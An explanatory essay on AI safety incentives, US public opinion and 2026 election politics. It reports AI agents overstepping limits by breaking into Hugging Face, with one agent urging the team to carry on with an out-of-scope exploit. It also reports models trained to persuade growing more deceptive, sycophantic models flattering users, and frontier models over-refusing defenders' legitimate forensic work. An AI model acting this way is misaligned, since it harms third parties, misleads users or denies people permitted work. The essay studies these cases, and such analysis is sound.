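# Can AI safety succeed if the public and companies do not care about it? Competitive incentives and what could change them

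## What would success mean, and whose concern does it depend on?

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models, and frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. Deploying firms build a developer's model into their own products or use it in their own work. Ordinary people also use the models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading systems every week.

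A safety method protects nobody until companies and people adopt it. Those who adopt it give something up, and the benefit often goes to others. Whether AI safety can succeed without wide concern among the public and companies therefore depends on what counts as success, and on who has to care and when.

### Aligned and unaligned AI

An aligned AI system does what its users and developers intend and keeps to the limits that protect other people. A system that fails at either is unaligned. Buyers have an obvious reason to avoid a system that disobeys them, but much less reason to avoid one that obeys them at a stranger's expense. For example, a company loses money if its accounting software ignores instructions, but it may gain money if the software hides income from the tax office at the company's request.

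Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the harm to others, and socially aligned if its goals include the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model that maximises the time people spend on a social network, and the model also makes its users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the model is not doing what he wanted because he gave it too narrow a goal, and he has a reason to fix it. If he finds out and carries on, the same model with the same effects is doing what he wanted, and only the rest of society has reason to object.

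Disobedient systems can also hurt outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (systems that act on a computer with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, called this a "misalignment incident". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes a message in which one agent described the exploit as "outside intended scope" but recommended continuing because other agents were doing it. Although the break-in harmed Hugging Face, OpenAI had its own reasons to prevent another, since few customers would pay for agents that attack other companies unasked.

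A seller has no such reason to fix a system that harms others on its user's behalf. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, describes "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their owner and obey the law only when doing so benefits that owner. They would still avoid crimes likely to get the owner caught. The article calls every built-in duty to obey the law "a tax on the principal's goals" and so predicts "healthy demand" for henchmen unless the law intervenes, though it grants that most people would prefer not to employ one. This prediction concerns future agents as capable as human experts, and it is based on reasoning about incentives rather than sales figures. Its less dramatic part, that many ordinary people might not mind an agent that bends a few rules for them, is more plausible.

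*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties (the AI system, the user, the developer and society) and counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one at another's expense. For instance, a developer might profit at users' expense from a model that flatters them and agrees with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Conversely, a system that favours its user at the developer's expense may be ethically unobjectionable but not commercially viable.

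Which limits count depends partly on what a society accepts. Most societies let a company use AI to take customers from a rival, even though the rival suffers. Korinek and Balwit accept that no society has a complete and agreed ranking of outcomes, and ask only that a system not contradict the rankings on which people do broadly agree, such as that saving lives is desirable. Großmann adds that whoever judges a system has to fix the target beforehand, because otherwise any bad outcome can serve as proof that the system was unaligned. For example, if an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, harm that transformers did decades later would not show that the system had been unaligned when it invented them.

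### From a method to protection

Before alignment research can protect anyone, researchers must find a method that works, a developer must build it into its models, the firms and users who deploy those models must keep it on, and every other developer able to cause the harm in question must adopt it too.

Finding a method depends on researchers and their funders caring about safety, though profit already motivates some of the work. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that alignment training makes language models better at following instructions, including the parts of a request that the user left unsaid. This makes them better products, but companies have less financial incentive to develop limits that protect outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended. Großmann goes further and argues that nobody can guarantee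 alignment across open-ended use, although narrow, well-specified targets are achievable. If that is right, finding methods will require continued funding from people who still care about the problem.

A small number of people at each developer decide whether to build the method in, and they need not wait for the public. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, though most such efforts remain voluntary. Korinek and Balwit expect developers to work harder on their own goals than on those of everyone else, for whom alignment "may be an afterthought". If managers lack concern, pressure can come instead from customers who insist on reliability, employees with firm ideas about what is decent to build, or the law. A law may apply to the AI system as well as to the company. For example, a regulator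 can check a lending algorithm for bias more easily than the judgement of individual loan officers.

Keeping the method on involves far more people, but most of them don't need to care about safety. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) observes that the developer chose, maintains and may revise every feature a user meets. A user who never changes the settings therefore gets whatever the developer shipped. Default settings work well when users are indifferent, but badly when a user wants the safeguard gone. Training will often make a model refuse a malicious request, but the user can try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to override its training. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and that the developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it.

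Whether every developer takes precautions matters a great deal for some harms and hardly at all for others. A hospital that buys a reliable model benefits even if another developer sells a bad one. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the one model that does not refuse, so ten careful developers give little protection if an eleventh is careless. Preventing this kind of harm depends on the least concerned developer, which may profit from its carelessness by gaining the customers the others turn down. Competition can also rush developers who do fear the outcome. The substitute for concern is a rule that binds every competitor at once. A national law does this only within its own borders, while companies in several countries train capable models. An industry norm can apply across borders, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

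Some harm would remain even if all of this went well. Public bodies that take comments or applications have always relied on the effort of writing them to limit how many they receive. Großmann points out that AI can make submissions so easy to write that they overwhelm these bodies, even if each system is properly doing what an honest user asked. Better alignment would not prevent this, so the public bodies will have to change how they work.

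### Who bears the harm

Some harms fall on the user. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as others on standard tests. Users have good reason to avoid such a model but can't easily recognise it.

Other harms fall on identifiable third parties, such as job applicants rejected by a biased screening program or people shown in sexual images made without their consent. These people are not the customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. They may be able to sue, but Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain how well existing liability law works when the developer, the deploying firm and the user each contributed to the harm.

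Other harms fall on everyone. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An engineered epidemic would threaten those developers' customers along with everyone else, and customers could not protect themselves by refusing to buy the product.

Economists use the word externality for a cost that falls on people other than those who chose the action. Korinek and Balwit apply it to AI systems that affect others without their agreement or any compensation. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm 2 million dollars, and without it there is a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does a billion dollars of damage, an expected loss of 10 million. The firm would bear 1 million of this loss, which is less than the safeguard costs, and other people would bear the remaining 9 million.

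| | Cost of the safeguard | Expected loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $2 million | $1 million | –$1 million |
| Everyone else | $0 | $9 million | +$9 million |
| Together | $2 million | $10 million | +$8 million |

The safeguard prevents losses worth five times its cost, but a firm that looks only at its own accounts leaves it out. The firm would leave out any safeguard against this accident that costs more than 1 million, though society gains from every one that costs less than 10 million. The firm need not be ignorant or malicious to decide this way. To change the decision, something has to improve the safeguard's return to the firm by more than 1 million. A court could make the firm bear over a fifth of the loss instead of a tenth. A regulator could threaten a fine with an expected cost above 1 million, or researchers could bring the price of the safeguard below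 1 million.

Customers could cover the firm's shortfall if they bear enough of the loss. Suppose 3 million of the 9 million falls on the firm's own customers, they know it, and buying the safer product would spare them. They should then be willing to pay up to 3 million more for it, which is more than the shortfall. If the whole 9 million falls on strangers, or if customers cannot tell which product is safer, they won't pay the extra money.

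The 2 million dollars in the example is an alignment tax. The *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the term as the extra cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. This can include lost speed or capability as well as money. According to the *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, another discussion site, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if aligning it doesn't reduce performance. At the other extreme, alignment eliminates all performance, and the only options are an unaligned system or none. The entry places the likely reality somewhere in between. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting people to pay the tax, individually or through coordination, and reducing it. Reducing it doesn't require anything from the public, and if the tax is small enough, even a fairly indifferent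 developer might pay it.

### Worrying, paying and voting

Caring about AI safety can mean worrying about it, paying for it, or voting for it. Worry alone doesn't change any of the figures in the table. People express worry in polls, and economists call what they say there their stated preferences. These may differ from their revealed preferences, which show in what they buy and use.

A person can also sensibly refuse to pay extra for a more careful firm's product and still vote for a rule that requires the safeguard. Suppose the accident would strike 9 million people whatever products they buy, so that the 9 million dollars of expected loss comes to a dollar each. Someone who pays extra for the careful firm's product still faces the same risk from the careless firm. Now suppose a rule makes the careless firm install the safeguard, and the firm passes the full cost on to those 9 million people.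 Each pays about 22 cents and avoids an expected loss of a dollar. But voting takes little effort and may express only a mild preference, and a vote protects people only once a legislature has written the rule and somebody enforces it.

In the optimistic view, safe AI will win because customers, insurers and governments will refuse systems they cannot trust, so developers will have to solve alignment to sell anything. In the pessimistic view, competition will defeat safety because developers and users gain by dropping safeguards that mainly protect other people, and only a few of them need to do so for the worst harms to occur.

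## Do the public and business buyers care about AI safety?

The optimistic view requires customers or voters to dislike unsafe AI enough to act. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them and that its development should slow down. Far fewer treat AI as the issue that decides their vote, and AI use has risen along with the worry.

### What people tell pollsters

Several national polls asked Americans about AI in September 2026, when leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, and 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized the network's own poll from about the same time as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI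 development but not stop it.

In an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. El Balad's Arabic-language report, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the results for all four.

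| Poll | Slower | Same pace | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 55% (slowing down would be good) | Not an option | 13% (slowing down would be bad) |
| AP-NORC | 64% (now too fast) | 27% (about right) | 8% (now too slow) |
| Quinnipiac | 30% stop pending a safety evaluation, 47% slow down | 14% | 5% |

The share wanting a slower pace ranges from 55% to 77% across the polls, and much of the difference probably comes from the wording. About a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or did not answer. Quinnipiac described both stopping and slowing down as ways to allow time to evaluate safety, which makes them easier to support, and the 30% who chose stopping were not asking for a permanent halt. Few people in any of the polls wanted AI to go faster.

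Americans felt much the same before the incidents of summer 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of 1,001 voters preferred to slow AI down in July 2023, while 8% preferred to speed it up. The think tank behind that poll, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, favours caution, but later polls by news organisations point the same way. Reuters/Ipsos did find that the share who think AI has a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, but the margin of error was 3 points, so the rise could be chance.

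Axios cites a KPMG study from February 2023 in which 71% of people across 17 countries believed AI regulation was necessary. They differed more over whether their governments could regulate AI. Confidence was 86% in China and 70% in India, but 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in the United Kingdom. The study came out a few months after ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about opinion in 2026.

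Some pollsters asked people to weigh safety against national advantage. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before leading the innovation race, according to El Balad, but 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China. People can hold both opinions, and these answers don't show how much of a lead they would give up for safety.

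Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Of these questions, this one came closest to including a downside of safety, but that downside would fall on the country as a whole. None of the questions covered whether respondents would accept a more expensive subscription or a model that refuses more of their own requests.

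### Which harms people have in mind

Worry about AI covers several fears, and alignment would help with only some of them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The larger group mainly fears a system that obeys a user who wants to hurt others, and buyers have the least reason to pay to prevent that kind of harm.

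Many people are at least as worried about jobs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 AP-NORC respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who was interviewed, mentioned the killer robots in *Terminator*, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which could happen even if the trucks' AI were perfectly aligned.

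The most effective opposition has been to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers describe their August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed building data centres in their communities. The researchers asked respondents to explain the opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life (such as noise) in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Only this last group gave a reason that concerned the technology itself, and some of them may not have been thinking of safety.

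Concern about AI's environmental impact has also grown quickly. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier.

Fear of AI and dislike of data centres are connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose a data centre in their community, while those who expect it to help society are more open to one. In a discussion described in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affect how people see data centres. He also warned against dismissing complaints about electricity and water as irrational. People answer an open-ended survey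 question with whatever comes to mind first, so someone who complains about water may also be afraid of AI.

However, a local ban on data centres does not make any model safer, and it may only move the computers elsewhere. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points to Google's announcement of a $15 billion data centre expansion in Malaysia. If bans became common enough to leave developers short of computing power, AI development might slow down, as many respondents wish, but a developer could still leave out a safeguard that protects strangers.

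### How many votes turned on AI

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats whose platforms included a hard line on data centres also ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

Data centres were on the ballot in 41 local contests, and Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. About half of the contests took place in Ohio, so they were not a cross-section of the country. Still, Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

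Survey results appear to differ widely on how much AI mattered to the vote for Congress. The figures below come from Mills, the Cato Institute, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding the vote for Congress | AI and data centres: under 1% |
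| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | AI: 1% |
| Gallup | Ranking of 11 issues | AI and data centres: 10th |
| Network exit poll | How large a factor data centres were | Crucial 23%, major 33% |

These results are compatible. Suppose 100 voters all care most about prices, and 56 of them also strongly dislike data centres. If a pollster lets them name only one issue, nobody names data centres, but if asked about data centres separately, 56 can call them a major factor. The first question better measures how many votes an issue could have decided by itself, and the second how many people had it in mind. So AI was decisive for very few voters, though more than half gave some weight to data centres.

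The NBC and CBS reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters also count as only one piece of evidence, because they share an exit poll. According to *2026 United States elections*, a reference article, six news organisations including both networks arranged to share one survey, run by the polling firm SSRS. Cato reports that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in that poll. None of these questions isolated safety. Most asked about AI and data centres together or about data centres alone, so the share of voters moved by fear of unaligned AI must be smaller than the totals suggest.

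There is some evidence that the issue helped Democrats. In the August survey described in Talking Points Memo, 48% of those who opposed data centres intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. However, this is a correlation, and some people may have adopted their view of data centres from candidates they already liked.

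Reason argues that data centres did matter, but concedes that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less to attack. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on President Trump and his economy. His explanation of the national result is more convincing, because few voters named AI as their top issue.

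Politicians still took the issue seriously. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres, but he still lost the election. An issue that decides few votes can change a politician's position if nearly everyone with an opinion is on the same side. After the election, Brent Buchanan, the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote. But when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

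### What the campaign money bought

Two networks with ties to the AI industry campaigned on opposite sides of AI regulation. Both used super PACs, American campaign groups that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future 25 million dollars, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

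By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two of its races still undecided at the time. Tech Influence Watch, a separate tracker, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, which is less than those two groups' combined spending.

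Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate does not mean that voters preferred its policies. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In one race that turned out to be competitive, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

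The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than 8.1 million dollars against him, and Public First spent about 15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed a candidate without defeating his cause. The group also lost support over the race, as Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of 25 million dollars amid protests from OpenAI employees.

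The candidates Leading the Future supported did not always agree with its funders. It spent over 2 million dollars on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Winning candidates backed by Public First include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of state AI laws in California and Colorado. But most of the money on both sides came from the technology industry, so the sums measure how much a few donors and companies care rather than how much the public does.

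### Why worried people keep using AI

Voters are both using AI more and worrying about it more. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which 48% used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June, and 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. These percentages add up to 111, so at least 11% of voters were in both groups, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly, and their worry had risen by 13 points.

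People do seem to hold back from some uses of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but only 10% would use it to decide whom to vote for. This may be because they doubt AI's accuracy or feel that the decision is their own.

People can use AI more and still care about safety. A worried person may use AI only for tasks that seem harmless, or because an employer requires it. Buyers' choices would reveal a preference for safety only if the products differed in safety and little else, and buyers rarely face such a choice.

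A developer's growth after an accident is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose a service has 100 customers, 10 leave because of an accident, and 30 join because of a new feature. The service has grown by 20% even though the accident drove away a tenth of its customers. To learn whether an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face put buyers off, researchers would need to count the customers who left separately from those who joined, and find out why they left.

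#### Buyers cannot see what they are paying for

Suppose customers would pay $3 a month extra for a model they knew to be safe, and making it safe costs the developer $2 a month per customer. Both sides would gain. But if half the models on sale are safe and customers cannot tell which, they will pay at most $1.50 extra for any of them. A careful developer then loses 50 cents a month on each customer, while a careless one keeps the whole $1.50. If careful developers respond by dropping their safeguards, customers have even less reason to pay extra, and eventually nobody sells a safe model. Economists call this adverse selection, and it could happen even if every customer cared about safety.

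A business can test a model more thoroughly than a consumer can. For example, a hospital could run a model on 1,000 old case notes and count the errors before it signs a contract. This works well for common mistakes. But if the model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of missing it. The trial also covers only the tasks the hospital wants done, so it would not show whether the same model helps a stranger attack a power grid.

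Some buyers may want fewer safeguards. According to the Cato Institute, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon centers on surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. On issues like these, a developer's safeguard can prevent what a customer wants to do, so a customer who knows about the safeguard may still prefer a supplier without it.

#### One purchase changes almost nothing

One customer who cancels an AI subscription, or pays extra for a careful firm's product, barely reduces a danger that everyone shares, and cancelling means losing a useful tool. A boycott could have an effect if enough people joined, but each of them would be slightly better off keeping the subscription and leaving the boycott to others.

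This helps to explain why so many people who use AI still tell pollsters that its development should slow down.

#### Voters doubt the people who would write the rules

Voting is a better outlet for this kind of concern, but worried voters disagree about whom to trust with overseeing AI. In the Fox News survey, 28% wanted the technology industry to do it, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. By September 2026, few wanted the industry left to itself, and most respondents in that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll said federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

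Confidence in politicians is not much higher. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed in May 2026 thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use. Most voters would therefore agree with a candidate who promised to regulate AI, but they might not believe the promise.

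## When does a less aligned AI give its user an advantage?

Buyers often can't tell which of two models is safer, but they soon notice which one wins them customers, agrees with them or finishes a job sooner. A less aligned model can be better at all of these. Sometimes the user benefits and other people are harmed. In other cases the developer benefits and much of the harm falls on users, even though they like the product.

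### Misleading customers, voters and readers

A company that uses AI to write its advertisements wants ads that sell, and a false claim may sell better than a true one. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open-weight models that, at 8 billion parameters each, are far smaller than frontier models. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

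Each model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then simulated 20 people, each with a different biography, and wrote down what each person thought of the two versions and which one they preferred.

El and Zou then trained the models on these reactions in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular version and trained the model to produce the more popular one, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. Their other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 people had thought, so it could learn which parts of a pitch had appealed to them. Neither method directly rewarded lying, and the models had instructions to remain truthful.

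Finally, the trained models competed against their original versions on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

The "6.3% increase in sales" in the abstract means simulated customers preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.3% of comparisons, 6.3 percentage points above the 50% expected if the two pitches were equally good. Nobody bought anything, and both pitches were for the same product, so the result doesn't show how much more of it a shop would sell.

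The abstract pairs this gain with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two come from different training runs. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3-point gain and raised the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product from 2.28% to 2.41%. Text feedback raised that share to 2.60%, which is the 14% rise and amounts to about 3 more misleading pitches per thousand. For elections, the abstract combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's harms. The table below gives only text-feedback results, so the win rate and harm in each row come from the same training run.

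| Harm measured | Model | Win rate against the original | Messages with the harm, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.69% | 29.87% |
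| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The harm rose in nine of the ten rows. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation almost tripled, though it still appeared in fewer than 1 post in 20. The exception was Llama's posts, which became more popular while disinformation fell by 29%, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more disinformation.

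Qwen's sales pitches also don't fit well with the idea that dishonesty gives an advantage. After rejection fine-tuning to make the pitches more successful, the share that misrepresented the product rose by 57%, to 1.43%, but the trained model won only 50.1% of comparisons. In most of the other cases, success and harm rose together, but this doesn't prove that the false claims caused the gains in votes or sales. To find out, researchers would need to show an audience the same pitch with and without the false claim.

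Some of the increases are also fragile. In three checks, GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the original Llama's sales pitches, and in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the pitches Llama wrote after text feedback, so the increase came entirely from one check. The effect was clearer when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated customers based on age, income and other demographic details. Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in all three checks. But with this second audience, disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

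Real people chose the product descriptions from the Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), about as often as the simulated customers did (55.9%). A share this far above half would be very unlikely if people had no preference. However, they were saying which description made them more likely to buy, and they had no product to compare it with.

One of the trained model's pitches advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone", a material that the product description never mentioned. A claim like this harms the buyer who wanted silicone and the honest competitor who lost the sale. In an election or on social media, it harms everyone affected by what voters and readers come to believe. American law forbids deceptive selling, but a company has to look for the 3 extra misleading pitches in a thousand to catch them. Developers can also refuse to help train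 such models. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI's safeguards rejected the election material, but the researchers found no comparable limits on training for sales or social media.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Flattery can also win customers, even though it misleads the customers themselves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three AI systems about their personal lives. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral, and one challenged their views. The systems were unlabeled and came in random order. When asked which system they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them. About 33% would have chosen it if everyone had picked at random.

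These people mostly chose it for reasons other than its advice, more often mentioning that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging system were more likely to credit it with objective advice. In a separate experiment, participants rated a sycophantic system above a neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but no better for practical advice. Yet other people surveyed by Ibrahim and colleagues placed far more importance on getting emotional support from friends and family than from AI. So people's stated preferences favoured an AI that gives advice, but many chose one that gives emotional support when they had the choice. Still, 45% preferred one of the other two systems, so a developer with a less flattering model would have plenty of customers.

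In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who were told they were justified rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their own likelihood of returning 13% higher. The 13% is a difference in average ratings on a 7-point scale, not in the number of people who would return.

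Some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism, because the comparison model disapproved of what people had done. But dislike of criticism is less likely to explain the whole effect, because most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment also preferred an agreeable system to a neutral one.

The flattering model left people about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants only imagined being in a conflict. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who had read a response that disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Flattery therefore also harms the other person in the quarrel, who isn't the developer's customer.

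People also have trouble recognising flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a response came from a human and others that it came from an AI. The second group trusted the response less, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

The researchers found similar behavior across 11 models on sale at the time, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the tests ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced those models, so the rates may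 no longer hold.

#### How a flattering model reached ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' approval can lead a developer to ship a model it didn't want. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

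OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company went ahead because users had responded well. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

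The users in the trial had liked the same behaviour that made the update unacceptable. Someone who enjoys a flattering answer will give it a thumbs-up, but may think less of a model that calls every idea brilliant. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Such blatant flattery lasted only a few days, but a developer that flattered its users more subtly might keep the higher ratings without a backlash. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem.

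### Refusing less

Some users want a model with fewer safeguards because the safeguards stop them from doing legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models hosted by their developers. The developers' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands.

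*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The defenders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attack data, and the stolen passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

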